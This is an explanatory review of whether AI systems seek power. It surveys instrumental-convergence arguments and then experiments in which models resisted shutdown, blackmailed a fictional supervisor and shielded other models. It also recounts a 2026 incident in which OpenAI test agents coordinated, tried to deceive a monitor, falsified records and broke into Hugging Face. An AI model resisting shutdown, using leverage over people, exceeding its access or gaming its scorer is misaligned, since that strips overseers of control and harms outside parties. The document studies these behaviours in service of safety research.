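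This shows that agents can perform better, which is a reason to expect companies to build them. But Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption. Airlines, for example, still put pilots in aircraft that can fly themselves for most of a journey. Agents have met much less resistance in work such as writing software, where mistakes do little harm and speed is profitable.

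Tools can also change the world without acting on it directly. Drivers follow Google Maps' directions, so the program alters the traffic it is supposed to describe. Critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused such programs of making traffic worse.

The engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his design, highly capable AI could be a large collection of services, each of which performs a limited task and then stops. His model case is a translation service, which would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but use it only to turn one text into another. One service would develop new services, so AI could improve quickly without any system rewriting itself. Customers could still buy agents as one product among many. But Drexler argued that a single, general,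 self-modifying agent would add nothing of value, because the collection could already do everything people might want from such an agent.

Contrary to one part of this picture, developers did not need a separate system for each task. A single language model can now translate, write programs and plan a holiday. Drexler also allows for services that coordinate other services, which raises another problem. If a customer tells a coordinator to make as much money as possible over the next year, the collection as a whole will pursue a broad objective, even if each part is narrow. Drexler does not claim that his design is safe in every form, and he says it would make dangerous agents easier to build.

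Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and his colleagues wanted to remove agency more thoroughly. Their *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data it receives and a second part that answers questions by drawing inferences from those theories. Developers train language models to imitate people and then to please them, and the paper traces much of the danger to that training. They would instead train a Scientist AI to explain what it observes. It could speed up research and act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely it was to cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

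The proposal for a guardrail assumes that agents will exist anyway. The guardrail would have to judge the plans of systems that may be as capable as itself, and companies would have to accept its delays and refusals. The old objection to Karnofsky also applies, because someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would best bring about some result, carry out the answer, and ask again. Keeping such a system a tool would therefore require controlling who uses it and what they connect it to.

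### What agents do in a long task

Companies have meanwhile built AI agents, as Gwern expected, most visibly for programming. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The agent finds the shop's payment code, reads it, and writes a small test that reproduces the fault. Its first repair fails the test. It reads the error message and tries a different repair, which breaks the refund page, so it changes that page too. If the record of its work grows too long for the model to handle at once, the software replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The agent may also hand parts of the job to other copies of the model. After dozens or hundreds of steps, the user sees a finished repair and perhaps a report.

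METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task of this sort can be before agents start to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its method. Researchers first time skilled people on a range of tasks, then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Such a curve has the form

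p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were four hours and b were 1, an agent would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated it at three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By METR's estimates, the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

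METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set take a person eight hours or longer, so few tasks can distinguish a very good agent from an even better one. How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. A measured 16 hours could therefore be about 11, or as little as six and a half.

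Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. The original tasks came mostly from software and research. In a separate note from January, METR (2026) reported similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. It put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Newer models may do better, but a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job for two working days.

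Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, and an agent may finish much sooner. Long horizons show that agents can pursue one objective through many steps and setbacks, since they could not otherwise complete the tasks. These systems are agents by Karnofsky's definition, but time horizons don't measure whether they keep any aim after a task ends.

### Are AI systems unified agents?

Boudry distinguishes an animal's lasting drives from a program's narrow, changeable targets, a difference that matters mostly after a task ends. He finds support in Drexler's 2026 essay *The Resource Frame*, which points out that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models. Software starts each model when it is needed and discards it afterwards, so there may be no lasting entity that could have an ambition. Learning from experience need not create one either. A fleet of robots can pool what each has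 learned and update them all, so the knowledge can outlast any individual robot.

The essay calls this "responsive agency", meaning intelligence that a system applies when somebody gives it a task or a role. It accepts that AI systems behave in goal-directed ways, some learned from human writing, and disputes only that a drive to survive appears by default. Developers could use responsive agency by dividing large projects as big organisations do. Some models would draft plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, and further models would carry it out with limited money and authority while others monitored the results.

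The essay argues that the burden of proof favours this view, because its opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while its supporters need only one design that does not. One such design would refute the claim that dangerous agents are inevitable, but it would not show that everyone will choose that design. The owner of a less careful system might save a lot of time by no longer having people make the decisions.

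Séb Krier of Google has similarly complained that the scenarios of AI development published by the AI Futures Project assume that AI abilities must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied that it expects many AIs with different goals, and that people inside AI companies talk about their models' motivations because doing so helps predict what the models will do. Boudry thinks this reply misses the point, which is whether any single system's aims are coherent enough to treat it as one agent.

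He is right about what Krier meant. Still, the group's remark about prediction suggests how to settle the question for a particular system, much as Dennett did for the chess computer. If someone can predict an agent's next steps for a week by assuming that it is trying to repair the payment system, its behaviour is coherent enough for that week. This kind of coherence doesn't require consciousness or a sense of self. One reader of Boudry's essay made the same reply, citing the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents as evidence that a system doesn't need malice to work against people, only great competence at pursuing a result.

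Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, uses a stricter definition of purpose. On his account, only systems that maintain, repair and reproduce themselves, as organisms do, have purposes of their own, and any other machine has only those of its programmers. Yet he doubts that a tool could have the abilities people hope for from advanced AI without becoming fully autonomous, and he sees an unavoidable trade-off between autonomy and control. His definition covers only what counts as a purpose, so it leaves open how a machine that does not meet it will behave when its programmers have specified the objective badly.

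A series of short-lived models can pursue a long-term goal by using a shared plan and a file of notes. A construction company can similarly spend thirty years on a railway while its entire staff changes, because contracts and drawings record the objective. Copies of one model also have the same weights, and so the same tendencies from training, which could push thousands of them in a similar direction even if they never communicate.

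Drexler's point is a stronger argument against the idea of an AI with its own long-term ambition. If each model stops when its task is done, and the notes contain only what the task requires, an aim that nobody assigned has few ways to carry over to the next task. People can also read the notes and disconnect the parts. How long this remains true depends on what companies sell. An assistant that remembers a client's affairs for years and acts without being reminded is worth more than one that forgets them every day, and building it requires the continuity that most of today's systems lack.

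## Could a machine without ambition still have a reason to seek power?

Money and influence help with almost any project, so people who want very different things pursue both. Someone who cares only about saving whales may still spend years raising money and lobbying ministers. The best-known argument that AI might take over is that the same reasoning applies to machines, even those with no desire to rule, so Pinker's and LeCun's point about evolved drives does not answer it.

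### Power as a means

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources in ways that harm other people. Nobody would have to program this behavior, because a robot that can work out what helps it win will find that it can't win games while it is off and that more computers help it choose better moves.

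Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the usual account of instrumental convergence in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. A machine that wants paperclips, for example, has a reason to keep that goal, because it can expect fewer paperclips if somebody reprograms it to want staples. Later writers grouped most of these under power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

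Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stay switched on, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a person reaches for its off switch, stopping that person is one way to get the coffee delivered.

A robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't always have a good reason to disable its off switch. If nobody is likely to switch it off in the next five minutes, disabling the switch only delays the coffee. The robot's goal also matters. Russell and several colleagues showed that a robot that aims to do what its owner wants, and is unsure what that is, has a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose it thinks that carrying on is equally likely to be worth 10 or -12 to its owner, and that she knows which. If it disables the switch and carries on, the expected result is a loss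 of 1. If it leaves the switch working, she will use it only in the bad case, so the expected result is a gain of 5.

Discussing catastrophes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so a machine that cares about harm should take the request into account. This reasoning fails if the robot is wrongly certain of what its owner wants, or if it cares about the coffee but not about her.

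Instrumental convergence concerns means, so the argument for danger also needs a claim about ends. Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have the sole goal of calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a machine would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anything that might stop it. Humans might try to stop it, and they are made of matter it could use. He began to sketch an argument from the two theses that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

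Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It gives us reason to doubt that a machine would become good simply by becoming more intelligent, but it does not imply that engineers will produce goals at random or that most machines will have bad ones.

### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

Russell illustrates the danger of a badly stated goal by imagining that people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. Pinker considers stories like this self-defeating. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand what people meant when they asked for a cure.

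The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from sharing it. A tax lawyer looking for a loophole generally knows what the legislature intended, and that knowledge helps her find one. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they still use contraception. If training had given the cancer machine a quick cure as its only final goal, it would know that people object to tumours, but it would treat their objections as an obstacle to plan around.

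The reply works best for a machine whose final goal is fixed before it learns what people mean. But language models receive their objectives in ordinary words, and their ability to interpret those words also shapes what they do. Someone who asks a present-day assistant for a quick cure for cancer will get a research plan. Pinker's objection has therefore become stronger against the worry that a machine will take an instruction too literally, but it is weaker against tendencies that come from training. The reward in the boat race produced a habit of circling that no instruction described, and a model can acquire such a habit even if it understands exactly what its developers would have preferred.

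### A choice between two doors

Suppose a machine must choose between door A, which leads to outcome a, and door B, which lets it choose among outcomes b, c and d. We know nothing about the machine's preferences, so we treat all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. The machine goes through door B whenever its favourite is b, c or d, which is true in 18 of the 24 rankings, or 75 per cent. With n outcomes behind door B, the figure is n/(n + 1), so 99 outcomes would raise it to 99 per cent. Door B is the more likely choice because more of the possible favourites are behind it, even though the machine does not value choice for its own sake.

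Shutdown resembles door A, because a machine that is off stays off, while a running machine can still reach many different states. Alexander Turner and four colleagues turned this intuition into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the machine's actions move it from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. They define the power of a state s as

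Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, V(s) is the most reward the machine can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. If each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the machine stays with the outcome it picks, its power is 0.5 behind door A and 0.75 behind door B. These are the average value of one random number and the average value of the best of three.

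In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains the main theorem informally. The theorem concerns two actions, one roomy and one narrow, that lead to separate parts of the environment. Once some states are relabelled, the paths open after the roomy action include a copy of every path open after the narrow one. For any assignment of rewards to states, if we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled assignments will favour the roomy action as the narrow one. For example, the narrow action might lead to one outcome, while the roomy action offers a choice of three. Rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1 can be shuffled among these four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of them favour the roomy action.

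The theorem covers only environments with this kind of symmetry, and only optimal policies, which training rarely produces outside small test problems. It also doesn't account for other people, though Turner and his colleagues conjectured, without proof, that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at others' expense when later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones.

Turner has since concluded that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI safety, and has written that he was wrong to disagree with a critic who said so. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan by scoring outcomes internally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A system is "retargetable", roughly, if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.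 If the machine at the doors identifies its favourite outcome only half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, it still goes through door B three times in four.

The assumption about preferences matters much more. Suppose developers train machines to prefer outcome a, and the training works 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent keep random preferences, and three quarters of those choose door B, so the share of all machines choosing B falls from 75 to 7.5 per cent. If there are n outcomes behind door B and training succeeds with probability q, that share is (1 − q) × n/(n + 1), which stays below 10 per cent when q is 0.9, however many outcomes are added. The theorem remains true because most possible rankings still favour door B, but few of the trained machines have those rankings.

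A 7.5 per cent chance is not very reassuring if something terrible lies behind door B and many developers are building machines. If ten companies each trained one machine, and the machines' failures were independent, the chance that at least one would choose door B would be about 54 per cent (1 − 0.925^10).

The calculation also assumes that training carries over to new situations. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind studied a model in which it does not. Training determines the machine's preferences about states it has visited, but leaves all possible preferences about other states equally likely. In this model, a machine facing the two doors for the first time would go back to choosing B three times in four.

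Thorstad objects that this describes current AI poorly. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will apply the same rule to an albino snake, because it has learned what theft is. That seems right for ordinary cases, but it is harder to be confident about a situation in which a machine could seize control, because developers cannot safely let it practise in one.

Results that depend on counting outcomes also change with how one divides them up. Suppose the machine can choose among nine carpet colours behind door A. There are now nine outcomes behind A and three behind B, so a machine with random preferences goes through B only a quarter of the time. Thorstad constructs a similar case, called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. A machine that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move around inside and count sheep. By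 the theorem's count, most reward functions would favour going there. If machines would really do so, engineers could simply add a Dreamland to overcome resistance to shutdown. But if machines would stay away because counting sheep is no more attractive than being off, the number of states is poor evidence of what a machine would choose.

### What random desires imply

Bostrom's conclusion could fail even if we grant that machines would have random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts this assumption for the sake of argument and asks what a perfectly rational machine, which he names Sia, would do. He first distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his projects, but he does not try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Likewise, if Sia's only goal is to bring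 someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology first would be irrational.

In Gallow's model, every complete way the world might turn out gets a random score for how well it satisfies an agent called Sia. All worlds have the same expected score, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and each world's score is independent of the others. If Sia has only two options and makes no further choices, it is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them brings great resources.

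Some biases appear when there are more options or longer plans. Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and averages are seldom extreme, so an option with a certain result is more often the best on the list, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three options, the most predictable is the best about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent. He sees no reason to think that gaining resources or intelligence makes the future more predictable for Sia. Becoming more intelligent might make it less predictable, since Sia could not tell in advance what it would choose afterwards.

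Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and would certainly take the first if its desires were altered. Keeping its present desires leaves both prizes available, as in the door problem with two outcomes behind door B. If all the scores come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow considers this tendency the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even that, arguing that an agent does not neglect any of its goals by abandoning one, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own.

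Finally, Sia favours choices that allow more choices later, as in the example of the doors. Gallow warns that this is not the same as wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible plans, so a Sia with random desires tends to favour it, even though each round carries a one in six chance of death. It is also not obvious that removing humans would leave Sia with more choices, since people constantly create new decisions for each other.

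Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. His argument shows that a drive for resources does not follow from rationality alone. It is less informative about the machines that companies build, because the random desires he gives his imagined agent, Sia, have almost no structure. Sia might love a world with exactly 4,016 whales and hate one with 4,017. Companies want machines to earn more money or cure more patients, and extra resources help with such goals. Companies also train their machines to respect limits, which the random model leaves out too. Gallow himself thinks that the danger depends on which desires AI systems actually develop, and that philosophers cannot settle this by reasoning alone.

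The philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he considers an agent that always maximises expected value and has random preferences. When the agent chooses between two paths, each makes certain lotteries available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one path offers every lottery the other does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. If that path extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would accept some risk to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern. A machine that survives can always do nothing, which gives it the same prospects as if it had been destroyed, and it can usually do other things as well.

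Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that when they do, no general measure of power can predict what every such agent will probably do. Suppose there are again four outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that would be satisfied with anything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, which guarantees success, because boosting a good outcome would give it only five chances in six. An agent that cares about a single prize should boost the prize, which gives it one chance in two instead of one in three. We can't say which path offers more useful power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

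The thesis predicts more when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Whether to seek it still depends on the alternatives. Suppose a machine values a successful grab for power at 1, a failed one at 0, and its prospects without power at u. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than u. A machine whose prospects are already 0.95 needs a better than 95 per cent chance, while one at 0.1 needs only a better than 10 per cent chance. In a world with many strong competitors, where absolute power is out of reach and attempts to gain power are dangerous, Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little.

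One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that making them safe will be hard, and he allows that they may dislike seeking power. But he says a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

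### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe slides between three claims of very different strength:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The claim that power would help a machine achieve its goals has good support. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has estimated the probability of an AI takeover, calls it true almost by definition, and Tarsney's results make part of it precise. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that its defenders need to explain what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. This objection is a problem for a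 general theory, but it gives little reason to doubt that a company's AI agent could earn more with a larger budget.

It is less certain that agents will pursue power, because they usually have several goals. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI agent might similarly want both to finish its task and to obey the person who tells it to stop. Still, any agent that completes long tasks must pursue small instrumental goals, such as getting access to a file, and in some experiments models have resisted shutdown. It is therefore plausible that agents will pursue modest kinds of power.

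Turner's theorem supports the catastrophic claim less than it seems to, because a machine that avoids shutdown might do so to take over or just to finish a calculation. Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown explains why a machine already trying to cause a catastrophe would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to cause one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without trying to destroy every rival, perhaps because they place at least a little value on the welfare of foreigners.

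Defenders of the catastrophic claim usually appeal to misalignment, and there are many small examples. Researchers rewarded one system for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but denies that they establish the catastrophic claim. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to care far too little about disempowering humanity, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything people would lose.

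Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to be misaligned to that degree, because they understand moral limits. He cites research from 2022 and 2023 and reports his own conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

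The conversation is good evidence that the model did not take its instruction as literally as Russell described. It is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do, because a fraudster could give the same answer and the question practically invited a refusal. Watching an agent in the middle of a long task, when a harmful shortcut is available and nobody has pointed it out, would be more informative. OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in in 2026, even though current models can readily explain why it was wrong. But the break-in fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad can still say that no known failure comes close to the degree his opponents need.

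His standard is also stricter than an argument about risk requires. He asks for reasons to think that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, whereas Carlsmith argues only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people and that the problem will grow until humanity loses control. Even a small share of dangerous systems could therefore matter, and the existing arguments do not show how large that share would be.

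## Have AI systems sought power or resisted shutdown so far?

Since 2025, researchers have tested how often language models seek power or resist shutdown by putting them in situations where doing so would help them. Some models have disabled shutdown programs, and one blackmailed a fictional supervisor. During a test in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company, though nobody had planned the break-in. Few people now dispute that AI systems behave this way, and the debate has shifted to why.

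### Models that would not stop

In the best-known experiment, the research group Palisade gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to receive the next one. Partway through, Palisade warned each model that running the command again would start a program to switch it off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models in the test (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

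When Palisade told the models in advance to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when Palisade explained that the models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their work, and to 2 per cent only after Palisade wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

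Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would switch it off. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
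|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown came after the task was finished | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 of their runs. The version with the threat of deletion is the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted most there.

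Gemini's written reasoning supports the same explanation. Models like this write out their reasoning before they act, although the text is not always a faithful account of what produced the action. When Gemini disobeyed the plain instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

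A model that shows no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own test, where it worked less well than their own wording. Whether a model accepts shutdown can therefore depend on how an instruction is worded.

Nanda and a member of the Palisade team have since agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task rather than a general wish to survive. This is good evidence against the idea that the models feared death, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, since Russell's coffee robot also resists shutdown only to finish its task.

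Nanda and his critics still disagree about how easily people can prevent the behaviour. Nanda thinks the worst dangers become manageable if developers can state a model's goals and limits in ordinary language and have it obey them. His critics reply that the sentence about shutdown worked because it named shutdown. They argue that a more capable agent with a longer task would find other unwelcome actions that help it complete the task, and that nobody could list them all beforehand.

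### Blackmail and loyalty in invented scenes

In an experiment that drew more attention, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4, an Anthropic model, access to a fictional company's emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to switch it off at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Conflicting instructions cannot fully explain the blackmail. In one version of the test, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them that the replacement system had the same priorities, yet most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

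The blackmail scenario resembles a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a compromising email, so a model trained on thrillers may simply be continuing the story, as Boudry and Krier would expect. The researchers had also left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *Instrumental Choices* that models behaved differently in these scenarios when the researchers changed how strongly the models believed they were being tested. The blackmail rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model would do in an ordinary office.

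Researchers at the University of California tested whether a model would protect a different model from shutdown. Some did, and Fortune (2026) reports that they did so more often when they knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

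Imitation of human writing explains this result more naturally than self-interest does, because keeping another model running seldom helps a model with its own task. If such loyalty also appears outside staged scenarios, it would be a problem for plans to have AI systems supervise one another, and for Boudry's expectation that obedient systems would help hunt down feral ones.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

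Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to reduce these doubts by placing the temptation in routine work. Their agents use a computer that has manuals, logs and an approved procedure for each job. In one task, the agent must preserve a long computation before a cost-control system ends it. It can save a copy and request more time, or disable the cost control. In another, a service is running out of budget, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. A third task gives the agent a chance to leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

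Each of the seven tasks has eight versions. The researchers varied whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear the rules were and how much depended on success. In one version they blocked the approved procedure, and in two they permitted the shortcut. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software scored each run by checking the state of the computer rather than the model's explanation of its actions.

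The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking it in about 17 per cent of their runs, while the other eight models took it in about 2 per cent of theirs. These figures include the versions in which the shortcut was allowed, so they are not quite rates of disobedience. They also come from tasks that all contain a temptation, which most real tasks do not.

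Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points. With 210 runs of each version, that is about 33 extra cases, more than a third of all the cases. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents seldom broke rules when an honest method was available, and did so much more often when the alternative was to fail. Employers could reduce rule-breaking by always giving agents an acceptable way to give up, but they do not always know which jobs are impossible when they assign them.

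### How good is the experimental evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. A serious failure on any of these made a study "speculative". Otherwise, its grade could range from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible".

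Self-preservation was graded "weakly plausible", as were strategic deception, which had the broadest evidence, and reward hacking, which is what the boat-racing system did. The ability to self-replicate without help was graded "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. The evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in, since they may just be repeating facts they have memorised about themselves. Loss of control as a whole was also graded "weakly plausible".

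These grades describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results over experiments that found nothing, but the evidence still came out weak. Complacency is an unlikely reason for the modest grade, because the two leading authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

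However, the review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Researchers may also be unable to collect better evidence responsibly, because the most realistic test of whether an AI system would escape is to give it a real opportunity. OpenAI accidentally did something close to this in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw, and no other method, to obtain hidden data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way. They had not intended this, and an agent could find out whether its program was one of these only by trying.

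METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of computing and could remove confidential material from their report.

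The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all install software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, found that it could leave messages in the store, and asked any other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

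The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the correct flag for every task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained them. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and wrongly concluded that a second AI system would read the record of each run and disqualify cheats. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to deceive this second system, which did not exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others to falsify their own records or interfere with the marking. One agent with a large budget did much of the organising and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

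The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for records that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to read data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours took part, and the total reached about 700. They gained access to private code and database records.

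At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. They had not found a general way to fool the scorer by then.

OpenAI had received warnings. Its agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and on 26 June one had gained administrator access to the same software store. The company switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and approved new experiments the next day. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had already contacted the FBI.

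### Why the agents joined in

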